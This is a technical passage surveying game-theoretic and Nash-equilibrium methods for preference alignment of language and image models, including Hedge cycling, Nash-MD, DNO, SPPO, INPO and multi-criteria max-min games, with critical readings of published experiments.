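The current policy cycles. As $a$ becomes common, $c$ starts to win, then $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $b$. One cycle takes a little under 80 rounds. In the table, the current policy's worst-case win rate is between 42% and 47%, while the average policy's rises steadily from 46.9% to 49.7%.

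The average settles because of what a complete lap requires. In this example, one Hedge step changes the ratio of $a$ to $c$ by

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a)}{\pi_{t+1}(c)} - \ln\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(c)} \;=\; P(a \text{ beats } \pi_t) - P(c \text{ beats } \pi_t) \;=\; \tfrac12\big(\pi_t(b) - 0.2\big).$$

So the ratio of $a$'s probability to $c$'s rises exactly when the policy plays $b$ more often than the minimax winner does, and falls when it plays $b$ less often. If the ratio returns to its starting value after a lap, the rises and falls must cancel, so the average probability of $b$ over the lap was exactly 0.2. The same argument for the other two ratios gives averages of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.3 for $c$. Even if the ratios don't return exactly to their starting values, the error in these averages shrinks as long as the ratios grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

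The laps in fact widen slowly. The minimax winner $\pi^*$ wins exactly half the time against every policy in this game, and with a step size of 1 this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \;=\; \ln \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)} - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; 0.$$

By this measure, no step brings the policy closer to the minimax winner. The divergence rises from 0.069 at the start to about 0.11 after 80 rounds. Smaller steps bring the path closer to a closed loop, but the policy still drifts away from the winner. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies a noisy version of the same rule and finds that, in games like rock-paper-scissors, the actual strategies end up concentrated near deterministic ones.

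The general regret bound is very loose here. For 80 rounds at step size 1, it guarantees only a 36% win rate, and the term that penalizes large steps would keep that guarantee below 37.5% no matter how many rounds were run.

### The average policy and the last iterate

Storing every network from a run takes a lot of space, so developers usually want to deploy only the last one. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) calls it unsatisfactory that the known no-regret results show convergence to equilibrium only on average.

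The practical version of SPO returns whichever round's policy does best on validation data, so it doesn't return the average policy either. In the three-group example, the best policy from the first 80 rounds comes around round 25 and has a worst-case win rate of about 48.5%. That's respectable, but finding it requires searching for each policy's worst comparator. Validation against a fixed opponent could easily pick the wrong policy, because the best policy depends on the opponent when preferences are cyclic.

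One remedy is an optimistic version of Hedge, which anticipates the next round by scoring each response at twice its current win rate minus its previous one. If a response's win rate is falling, the policy starts to move away from it early, which can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. Swamy and colleagues mention an optimistic algorithm as a way to make the last iterate converge, but their experiments don't use one.

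In a second approach, each player plays the running average of the original algorithm's policies, so the average is the current policy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) proves that this works for a large family of games. Because payoffs are linear, the players can subtract one round's feedback from the next to recover the scores that the original algorithm needs. With an optimistic algorithm, the last iterate's error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / T$. The method suits a table of probabilities better than a neural network, which would have to represent the average policy in its weights.

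*GARIP* (2026) tries a looser version of the idea, in which a penalty pulls the policy towards its own running average. The paper proves that the last iterate converges if the policy starts near the equilibrium. In the experiments, the method tied with its alternatives overall and did better only in games where plain self-play cycles. Munos and colleagues instead use a KL penalty to make the last iterate converge, but this penalty changes the game they solve.

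### When one policy is clearly best

The policy cycles only if the preferences contain a cycle. If one response beats all the others, the policy can settle on it, and training can be much faster. Swamy and colleagues prove that with Hedge, the error then shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about twice as many rounds instead of four times as many.

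The proof assumes that one policy beats every other by at least some margin $\Delta$, and that no two of the others differ by more than $\Delta$. For example, the best policy might win at least 70% of the time against each of the others, while none of the others wins more than 70% of the time against another. Some ordinary cases don't meet these conditions. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. The first beats the second 62% of the time, but the second beats the third 73% of the time, so no $\Delta$ satisfies both conditions.

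The conclusion still holds in that case for a simpler reason. Under Bradley-Terry, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any opponent, so Hedge shifts probability towards the best response in every round, and the probability of the others falls exponentially. The more general bound is also proportional to the number of policies, so it is useless for a language model unless only a few responses matter.

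### The experiments of 2024

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small games and simulated robots and left language models to future work. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons from the current policy. This baseline is stronger than the usual RLHF pipeline, which fixes the reward model before the policy starts to change. Freezing the reward model partway through training made the baseline's results consistently worse. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy networks. The robot experiments used 10 random seeds.

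The first experiment had three options and three groups of raters, each with a preference between only two of the options. Groups of 50%, 20% and 30% would produce the win rates of the three-group example. Across a range of group sizes, SPO matched the minimax winner almost exactly, while the reward model typically led to a policy that always chose one option. SPO's result is an average over all 50 million training steps, so it supports the theorem's claim about the average policy but doesn't show that the final network performed well.

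The second task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preference function compared where two attempts ended. An attempt lost to any that finished within 45 degrees ahead of it around the starting point, and finishing further out was better, up to a distance of 10. A good policy should therefore end at every angle equally often. During training, the robot's final position swept round in full circles at a distance of about 10, so the policy behaved correctly on average, but at any one time it was heading for a particular part of the circle, like the current policy in the Hedge example. The preference function in the printed code isn't antisymmetric. When two attempts both end further out than 10, each gets 0.3 for distance, so if one also gets the 0.7 for angle, their scores add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Lines 1 and 4 of the proof don't apply to such scores,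 so the Ant result illustrates cycling but doesn't test the theorem.

Preferences in the DMControl tasks, a standard set of simulated control problems, had no cycles because the attempt with the higher true reward always won. SPO learned at least as fast as the baseline, even though this setting should favour a reward model. It also used fewer comparisons, 1 million against 2.5 million, though neither method was tuned to reduce them.

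SPO did worse when Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels at random. It still matched the reward model on some tasks but was noticeably worse on others. Random flips move every win rate towards 50% without changing which attempt is better, so the ideal solution stays the same and only the training signal gets noisier. SPO estimated each win rate from 100 recent attempts, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A reward model can average out more of the noise because it learns from comparisons across many updates. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training a model of the preference function might give SPO the same advantage.

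In the last task, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the reward from the final quarter of each attempt below a limit. A robot that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times the limit. Policies trained with SPO consistently exceeded that total, while policies trained with a reward model often struggled to. The reward model scored each time step separately and added up the scores, so it couldn't express a rule that applies only to the final quarter. A reward model that scored whole attempts could have expressed it, since the rule ranks attempts without cycles. Reward models for language models usually score whole responses, so SPO's advantage in this task may not carry over to language models.

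## Nash methods for language models and the KL penalty

A language model starts from a reference policy that already writes well, and a preference model is usually most accurate on the kind of responses that policy produces. Many game methods for language models therefore penalise policies for moving away from the reference policy, as RLHF does. The penalty damps the cycling that keeps plain self-play from converging, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every rival.

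### A penalty for both players

Munos and colleagues charge each player a KL penalty. The learner's payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') = P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparator's penalty counts in the learner's favour, so the two players' payoffs still add up to 1. Neither player can change the other's penalty, so each simply maximises its win rate minus its own penalty. (PROSPER, a method for several criteria, penalises only the comparator.)

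The win rate is linear in each policy and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the payoff is strictly concave in $\pi$ and strictly convex in $\pi'$. Sion's theorem still gives an equilibrium, and its value is still 1/2 by antisymmetry. The strictness also makes the equilibrium unique. The only best response to an equilibrium policy $\pi^*_\tau$ is $\pi^*_\tau$ itself, so every other policy scores less than 1/2 against it. A second equilibrium policy would have to score at least 1/2 against every policy, including $\pi^*_\tau$, so there cannot be one. Without the penalty there can be many minimax winners. For example, if $b$ were replaced by two identical copies, they could split its 20% in any proportion.

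The equilibrium policy satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*_\tau)/\tau}.$$

This is the RLHF formula, with a response's win rate against the equilibrium policy as its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the game can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. Rewards in RLHF have no such limit, so the same $\tau$ can give a strong penalty in one method and a weak one in the other.

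When the choice of policy is restricted, the policy with the highest average reward can lose to another allowed policy more than half the time, even if Bradley-Terry describes the preferences exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward mixes only the first two responses, but a policy that always gives the third beats it 50.5% of the time. The second response's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot, but its effect on the win rate is limited because a response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons. A strong KL penalty can impose roughly the same restriction.

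### What remains of the 50% guarantee

The equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every rival on the regularised payoff. For win rates, this means

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \text{ beats } \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A comparator can beat the learner more than half the time only if it is further from the reference policy than the learner is. Munos and colleagues set $\tau = 0.008$ in their language model experiments, so a comparator whose KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 units larger than the learner's might win up to 58% of the time. At a difference of 62.5 units, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the win rate.

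Suppose a good response beats an ordinary one 80% of the time, but the reference policy gives the good one only once in 1,000 tries. With $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium policy gives the good response just 2% of the time, and a rival that always gives it beats the equilibrium policy 79% of the time. With $\tau = 0.03$, the equilibrium policy gives the good response 96% of the time, and the same rival wins only 51% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives the good response more often than the ordinary one when the reference policy's probability for it exceeds about $e^{-0.3/\tau}$, where 0.3 is the difference between its 80% win rate and 50%.

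In the three-group example, the loss is small because the reference policy is uniform, so no response is rare under it. With $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium policy plays $a$, $b$ and $c$ about 44%, 32% and 24% of the time, and its worst-case win rate is 47.5%. With $\tau = 0.01$, the worst-case win rate is 49.7%.

Developers may be glad to accept this tradeoff. If a response is rare under the reference policy because it exploits a flaw in the judge, a policy that ignores it is better than one that uses it to win more comparisons. But nothing in the game distinguishes an exploit from a rare good answer.

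### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues solve the regularised game with an algorithm called Nash-MD. The MD stands for mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes Hedge. Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Score every response by its win rate against this mixture.
3. Update from the mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \text{ beats } \tilde\pi_t)}$.

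The mixture is geometric, meaning it averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs only in step 2, where it scores responses against $\pi_t$ itself.

The proof tracks the distance to the equilibrium policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_t) + \eta\left[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^*_\tau \text{ beats } \tilde\pi_t)\right] + 2\eta^2.$$

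The bracket is never positive, because $\pi^*_\tau$ scores at least 1/2 against every policy. Each round therefore removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the distance and adds an error of at most $2\eta^2$. The argument assumes that the equilibrium policy exists, which has to be proved separately, here with Sion's theorem. The SPO proof instead constructs the solution it needs.

With a constant step size, the bound on the distance levels off at $2\eta/\tau$. If the step size shrinks as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the bound after $T$ rounds is

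$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

This bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store the earlier ones. It doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, but it depends heavily on $\tau$. Reducing the divergence to 0.01, which keeps every win rate within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's, takes 80,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$ and 12.5 million at $\tau = 0.008$.

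Convergence on small games is much faster than the bound suggests. In the three-group example with a step size of 1, Hedge's iterates circle the minimax winner, and the circles grow by about 0.4% per round. With the KL penalty, they shrink by about 0.6% per round at $\tau = 0.01$ and 10% at $\tau = 0.1$. Ordinary mirror descent does about as well here as Nash-MD.

### Summarising Reddit posts

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with policy gradients. The current policy writes a response $y$, an opponent writes $y'$, and the update changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

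$$P(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The opponent is again a mixture of the current and reference policies. Computing a geometric mixture over whole responses would require summing over every possible response, so the implementation mixes the two policies' predictions one token at a time. This gives a different distribution, and Munos and colleagues do not analyse the difference. They also tune the reference policy's share of the mixture separately. A share of 0 gives plain self-play, and a share of 1 means playing against the fixed reference policy.

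Munos and colleagues fine-tuned T5X-L, a small model by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts. A 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons supplied the training signal, and the much larger PaLM 2 judged the results. The best of the 14 models had a reference share of 12.5% and beat all the others, including an RLHF model (60% to 40%) and self-play (59% to 41%). Self-play roughly tied with RLHF. They warn that the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, since the RLHF model was trained with a reward model and the others with a preference model.

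The most informative result is that the model trained against the fixed reference policy lost to the self-play model 79% to 21%, although both used the same preference model, penalty, number of steps and fresh responses. A likely reason is that the model trained against the reference policy came to beat it 94% of the time. When nearly every response wins, the win rate barely distinguishes the best responses from the others. This would happen even if the preferences had no cycles.

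Part of self-play's advantage over RLHF also seems specific to the preference model used in training. Under that model, its regularised payoff against RLHF was 74%, but with PaLM 2 as the judge, its summaries won only 49% of the time. The 74% includes the KL terms, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### Regression instead of reinforcement learning

Policy gradients need a lot of sampling, and Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, look for something cheaper. The obstacle is that Hedge has to rescale the probabilities of all possible responses. The scaling factor cancels when we compare two responses:

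$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} = \eta\,\big(P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t) - P(y' \text{ beats } \pi_t)\big).$$

A developer can therefore sample pairs of responses and train the network until the left side matches the right. (Here $\eta$ is always the step size, though some papers use it for the inverse.)

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) does this with a cross-entropy loss, and Rosset and colleagues prove that the average policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game. The practical version trains only on pairs of responses that the judge rates very differently, and some of the responses come from GPT-4. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that its loss is the same as DPO's, except that the latest policy replaces the reference policy.

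SPPO, a 2024 method whose full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization, is the same as SPO's, works on one response at a time. It estimates the response's win rate against the current policy and uses a squared error to fit

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \approx \eta\left(P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t) - \tfrac12\right).$$

Responses that win more than half the time become more likely. This update approximates the logarithm of the scaling factor as $\eta/2$, which is accurate only when the step size is small.

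Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) solves the regularised game without estimating win rates. Let $h(y,y')$ be the left side of the equation for pairs, with $\pi_t$ replaced by the geometric mixture $\tilde\pi_t$ from Nash-MD. INPO samples two responses, asks the judge for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimises

$$\left(h(y_w, y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

Every pair can have the same target because the judge's verdicts average out. If $y$ beats $y'$ 60% of the time, then 60% of the labels pull $h(y,y')$ towards $\eta/2$ and 40% pull it towards $-\eta/2$, for an average of $0.1\eta$. Averaging over opponents drawn from the current policy then recovers the win-rate difference.

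Wu and colleagues point out that the argument requires both responses to come from the current policy, so INPO needs fresh data even in theory. Implementations don't always fully meet this condition. In a 2026 comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO sampled eight fresh responses per prompt but trained only on the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins.

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) aims for a last iterate that solves the original game. It repeatedly solves the regularised game, each time making the solution the new reference policy. In the three-group example with $\tau = 0.1$, the worst-case win rate rises from 46.7% for the uniform reference policy to 47.5% after the first solution and 48.4% after the second. Because the reference policy changes, the policy can drift far from the initial model, which removes some of the protection the penalty was meant to provide.

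| Method | How it updates the policy | Game | What converges in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Policy gradient against a mixture with the reference policy | Regularised | Last iterate |
| DNO | Cross-entropy on pairs, in practice a DPO-style contrastive loss | Original | Average policy |
| SPPO | Squared error on each response's win rate | Original | Average policy |
| INPO | Squared error with one fixed target for all pairs | Regularised | Last iterate of the exact update, with suitable step sizes |
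| MPO | KL-penalised updates with a reference policy that moves | Original | Last iterate |

The convergence results assume that the network carries out each update exactly or nearly so.

In 2024, DNO raised the length-corrected win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. Rosset and colleagues reported this as the best result for a model of its size. But GPT-4 chose the preferred responses during training and wrote some of them, so the experiment combines self-play with learning from a stronger model.

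### More than two players

Wu and colleagues argue that a single opponent is too narrow and propose a game with $n$ players. Each policy moves towards the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and favours responses with a high average win rate against them:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(y \text{ beats } \pi_j^{(t)})\Big).$$

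The average policy provably converges if all players share one judge. But if the players also start from the same policy, they stay identical, so the extra players have no effect and the formula reduces to Hedge playing against itself.

The practical version replaces the other players with earlier versions of the model. These appear in the loss only as policies to stay close to, and never generate responses for the current policy to beat. This resembles GARIP's pull towards a running average more than a contest among several opponents. In another version, each player has its own reward model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence proof doesn't apply to this version, because the game is no longer constant-sum.

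They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with the reward model ArmoRM as the training judge and GPT-5-mini as the final judge. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length, and Arena-Hard scores are plain win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Multiplayer, earlier versions as opponents | 57.3 | 52.3 |

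On AlpacaEval 2, the multiplayer method leads INPO by 1.2 points. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone can give a score a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and variation between training runs adds to this. The lead on Arena-Hard is larger and harder to dismiss as noise. Wu and colleagues also highlight that their method was the only one to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its score of 3.3% means it solved one problem out of 30.

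### Responses the policy never samples

All these methods learn from responses that the current policy happens to write. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (June 2026) proves that this can fail badly. In a game constructed for the proof, INPO with $n$ samples per round stays a constant distance from equilibrium for all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

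$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)}.$$

This result is uninformative at $\tau = 0.1$, but at $\tau = 0.01$ INPO could draw 1.8 billion samples and still have a 90% chance of failure.

The example with a good and an ordinary response suggests why. Suppose the reference policy gives the good response once in a million tries. With $\tau = 0.02$, the equilibrium policy gives it 77% of the time, but a model that starts from the reference policy will need about a million samples to produce it once. With a weaker penalty, the equilibrium policy can give a high probability to even rarer responses, but they are no easier to find by sampling.

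The paper's remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a policy used only to generate informative responses. These are responses on which the current policy could still differ greatly from some alternative, given the limited data collected on them so far. An extra term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the previous one. ENPO's bound does not depend exponentially on $1/\tau$, but the number of samples in round $t$ grows roughly as $t^3$. A variant with a better bound must solve a full game as a subroutine.

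In its experiments, the paper replaces the search for informative responses with an approximation that needs less computation. It trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the training judge, and repeats every configuration three times. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge, the starting model scored 28.6%, INPO 45.8% and the best exploratory version 47.9%. On Arena-Hard, the same three models scored 36.4%, 50.8% and 55.1%.

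At INPO's default step size, however, the exploratory method did no better than INPO (44.3% on AlpacaEval 2). It did better only with larger steps, and at eight times the default step size, INPO scored below the starting model. Most of the runs with larger steps also used a weaker KL penalty. The term that keeps successive policies close together could explain much of the exploratory method's stability at larger steps, so the scores are weak evidence for exploration.

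### Image generators

Hardly anything in the regularised game depends on the responses being text. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply it to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. They assume that preferences depend only on the finished image and derive the same update as INPO, with each response replaced by the whole sequence of steps that led to an image. A single parameter balances staying close to the reference model against staying close to the previous version. The loss has the same form as DPO's at one extreme of this parameter, and only the previous version matters at the other.

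Hu and colleagues replace INPO's squared error with DPO's logistic loss. Minimizing a logistic loss on the difference between two scores fits a Bradley-Terry model, and this fit is repeated on new data in every round, although they present the method as free of the Bradley-Terry assumption. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, and report consistent gains over earlier preference methods.

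### The game, fresh data, the judge and length

The Gemma and Llama experiments can't show that handling cyclic preferences helps, because their training judges were reward models, which can't produce cycles. Without the KL penalty, the minimax winner under such a judge is the response with the highest reward, and any gain over DPO must come from something else. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also wouldn't reveal the game's main benefit, because they measure the win rate against one fixed opponent rather than the worst one.

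The effect of fresh data is hard to separate from the effect of the game, because fresh data consists of the current policy's responses, and the current policy is also the opponent in self-play. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons among these responses ranks them by Borda score, which is then their average win rate against the current policy, exactly the score that self-play uses. When preferences are close to even, the fitted reward is about four times this win rate, plus a constant. Repeating DPO on fresh samples, with the latest policy as the reference, therefore takes roughly the same steps as Hedge. Munos and colleagues mention a similar finding, that IPO, a relative of DPO, approximates the Nash equilibrium when trained on fresh samples.

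Two comparisons come close to separating the causes. The summarisation experiment kept the judge and the fresh data the same and changed only the opponent, and the policy trained against the moving opponent won easily. RLHF, which has no opponent, did as well as self-play in that experiment. In the Llama experiment, INPO scored 5 points more on AlpacaEval 2 than XPO, an exploratory version of DPO, with the same prompts, reward model and number of rounds. But XPO takes half its responses from the reference policy, so INPO's fresher data could explain the difference as easily as its loss.

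Longer answers probably don't explain all of the gains, since those on AlpacaEval 2 remain after a correction for length. They may explain some of the gains on Arena-Hard, where the reported scores have no such correction. The multiplayer method leads INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard and 1.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and the exploratory method's lead is about twice as large on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval 2. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so these differences are only weak evidence that length contributes.

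A cleaner test would start from one model and train two policies with the same pairwise judge, on prompts where the judge's preferences form stable cycles. One policy would be trained with a game method, and the other with a reward model that developers keep refitting to new comparisons, like the baseline in the SPO experiments. Both would write answers of similar length. The test would measure each policy's win rate against an adversary trained to beat it, then use a second judge to check whether the result carries over.

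## Several criteria: why the order of play begins to matter

The Nash methods for language models use one verdict from the judge on each pair of responses. A judge that works through a checklist gives one verdict per item, so each comparison produces a list of win rates, one per criterion. A cautious developer might score a policy by its lowest win rate. Each criterion alone defines an ordinary preference game with a minimax winner. But with this scoring, there may be no policy that guarantees 50%, and the learner can gain by moving second even if both players randomize freely.

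### Two responses and two criteria

Suppose response $a$ always beats $b$ on criterion 1 (accuracy, say), and $b$ always beats $a$ on criterion 2 (brevity). Bhatia and colleagues use this example as the strongest possible trade-off between two options. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$ and the comparator plays it with probability $q$, the learner's win rates are

$$P_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p-q}{2}, \qquad P_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{p-q}{2}.$$

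The lower of the two is

$$\min(P_1, P_2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{|p-q|}{2}.$$

The learner therefore wants to match the comparator, and the comparator wants to be as different from the learner as possible. If the learner commits first, the comparator picks whichever pure response is further away:

| Learner's policy | Worst criterion against always $a$ | Against always $b$ | Secured |
|---|---|---|---|
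| Always $a$ ($p=1$) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% $a$ | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Half and half | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always $b$ ($p=0$) | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The max-min value is 1/4, at $p = 1/2$. If the comparator commits first, the learner copies it and ties on both criteria, whatever $q$ is, so the min-max value is 1/2.

With one criterion, the max-min and min-max values are always equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides. Here the max-min value is 1/4 and the min-max value is 1/2, because the worst-criterion payoff isn't antisymmetric. When the learner always plays $a$ and the comparator always plays $b$, each scores 0 on its own worst criterion, so the two scores add to 0 instead of 1.

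The min-max value is 1/2 for any number of criteria. A learner that moves second can copy the comparator, which gives it 50% on every criterion. The comparator can hold it to 50% by playing the minimax winner for one criterion, since the learner then can't win more than half the time on that one. The difference between the two values is therefore what the learner loses by committing first. This loss is zero exactly when a single policy is a minimax winner on every criterion.

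### Self-play without a signal

In self-play, the current policy is its own opponent, so $p = q$ and the worst-criterion score is 1/2. Changing $p$ with $q$ fixed lowers this score. Every policy is therefore its own best reply, and training gives no signal to move away from the starting policy. Always answering $a$ gets the same self-play score as mixing evenly, although always answering $a$ guarantees only 0% and mixing evenly guarantees 25%.

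Scoring each response separately by its own worst criterion makes things worse. Suppose the current policy plays $a$ 60% of the time. On criterion 2, $a$ ties with itself and loses to $b$, so its score is 30%. On criterion 1, $b$ ties with itself and loses to $a$, so its score is 20%. Hedge then makes $a$ more common, which raises $a$'s score further, until the policy almost always answers $a$. The policy stays at the even mixture only if training starts exactly there.

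The four-line proof for self-play fails at its last two lines, which need linearity and antisymmetry. A policy that always answers $a$ has zero regret here, because no fixed policy would have scored above 1/2 against copies of it. But low regret no longer guarantees a good score against other rivals.

### Which condition fails

Only the convexity condition of Sion's theorem fails. The theorem requires the payoff to be concave in the learner's policy and convex in the comparator's, but the minimum of several linear functions is concave in both.

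A comparator can hold a learner that mixes evenly to 25% by always answering $a$ or always answering $b$, but if the comparator mixes the two evenly, the learner scores 50%. Even the weaker version of Sion's condition requires that mixing never leave the comparator worse off than both of the pure responses it mixes, so the condition fails here. It fails because the judge averages each criterion over the comparator's responses before taking the worst. Answering $a$ hurts the learner on criterion 1 and answering $b$ hurts it on criterion 2, so averaging them raises the learner's worst score.

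Zhang and colleagues conclude that the minimax theorem no longer holds when the worst criterion counts, and that existing self-play methods can't be extended directly. They write the worst criterion as a choice of weights $w$ on the criteria, so the adversary chooses both $w$ and a rival policy $\pi'$ to minimise the weighted average of the learner's win rates. Random weights don't help an adversary that has to commit first, as long as it draws the criterion and the response independently, because a learner that copies $\pi'$ gets 50% on every criterion and so 50% under any weights.

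### Drawing the criterion and the response together

The repair is to let the adversary link the two draws. The following calculation needs nothing beyond von Neumann's theorem for finite tables. Let the adversary choose a pair, consisting of a criterion and a response, and let it randomise over pairs. The learner's win rates are:

| Learner's response | $(1,a)$ | $(1,b)$ | $(2,a)$ | $(2,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
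| $a$ | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| $b$ | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the adversary plays $(1,a)$ and $(2,b)$ equally often, the learner wins 25% of the time with either response, and so with any mixture of them. If the learner mixes evenly, it wins at least 25% of the time against every pair, so the value is 1/4 whichever player commits first.

In general, with $n$ responses and $k$ criteria, the table has $n$ rows and $kn$ columns, and

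$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\sum_{j,y'}\mu(j,y')\,P_j(\pi \text{ beats } y') \;=\; \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j,y'}\mu(j,y')\,P_j(\pi \text{ beats } y'),$$

where $P_j$ is the win rate on criterion $j$ and $\mu$ is the adversary's distribution over pairs. The payoff is linear in $\pi$ and in $\mu$, so the theorem applies.

The larger table doesn't change what the learner can guarantee by moving first. Once its policy is fixed, a worst-case comparator can put all its weight on one response, and that response and its worst criterion form a pair in the table. But the value when the learner moves second falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The minimax theorem therefore fails when the adversary chooses a policy and holds when it chooses pairs, although the learner's problem is the same in both games.

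But the new game is not symmetric. The learner chooses responses and the adversary chooses pairs, so one policy can't play both roles. The value also varies from problem to problem, so a developer can't judge a policy by how close it comes to 50%. Training needs either a second player that keeps track of pairs or a direct way to calculate the adversary's reply. PROSPER, the method of Zhang and colleagues, calculates the reply directly by using a KL penalty on the comparator.

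### How low the guarantee can go

With $k$ criteria, the learner can always secure a win rate of at least $1/(2k)$ on every criterion. It finds the minimax winner for each criterion and plays these $k$ policies equally often. On any criterion, it then plays that criterion's own winner $1/k$ of the time and wins at least half of those comparisons.

It can't always do better. Suppose there are $k$ responses, each of which always beats all the others on one criterion of its own. An adversary that picks a criterion at random and plays the response that wins on it limits every policy to $1/(2k)$. This is the 25% in the example with two criteria, and it falls to 5% for a checklist of ten items.

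Such extreme conflicts seem unlikely in practice. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time on criterion 1 and loses to it 70% of the time on criterion 2. The best first move plays $a$ a third of the time and secures 43.3%, less than 7 points below 50%. Always answering $b$ secures 40%. In general, if two responses conflict and the winning rates on the two criteria exceed 50% by $m_1$ and $m_2$, the shortfall from 50% is $m_1 m_2/(m_1+m_2)$, which is never more than the smaller margin. The shortfall is therefore small whenever the responses nearly tie on one criterion, even if the other is one-sided.

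### Blackwell's target sets

The gap between moving first and moving second in games with several payoffs has long been known. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers. A player can't simply maximize such a payoff, because one list may be better in its first entry and worse in its second. Blackwell therefore set a target set $S$ of acceptable lists and asked whether the player can guarantee landing in it.

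Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, separate two versions of that question:

- $S$ is satisfiable if the player has one strategy that lands in $S$ whatever the opponent does.
- $S$ is response-satisfiable if, for every strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply that lands in $S$.

A satisfiable set is always response-satisfiable, since the player can use the same strategy in reply to every opponent strategy. When the payoff is a single number and the target is "at least $c$", the target is satisfiable exactly when the max-min value is at least $c$, and response-satisfiable exactly when the min-max value is at least $c$. These values are equal by von Neumann's theorem, so the converse also holds.

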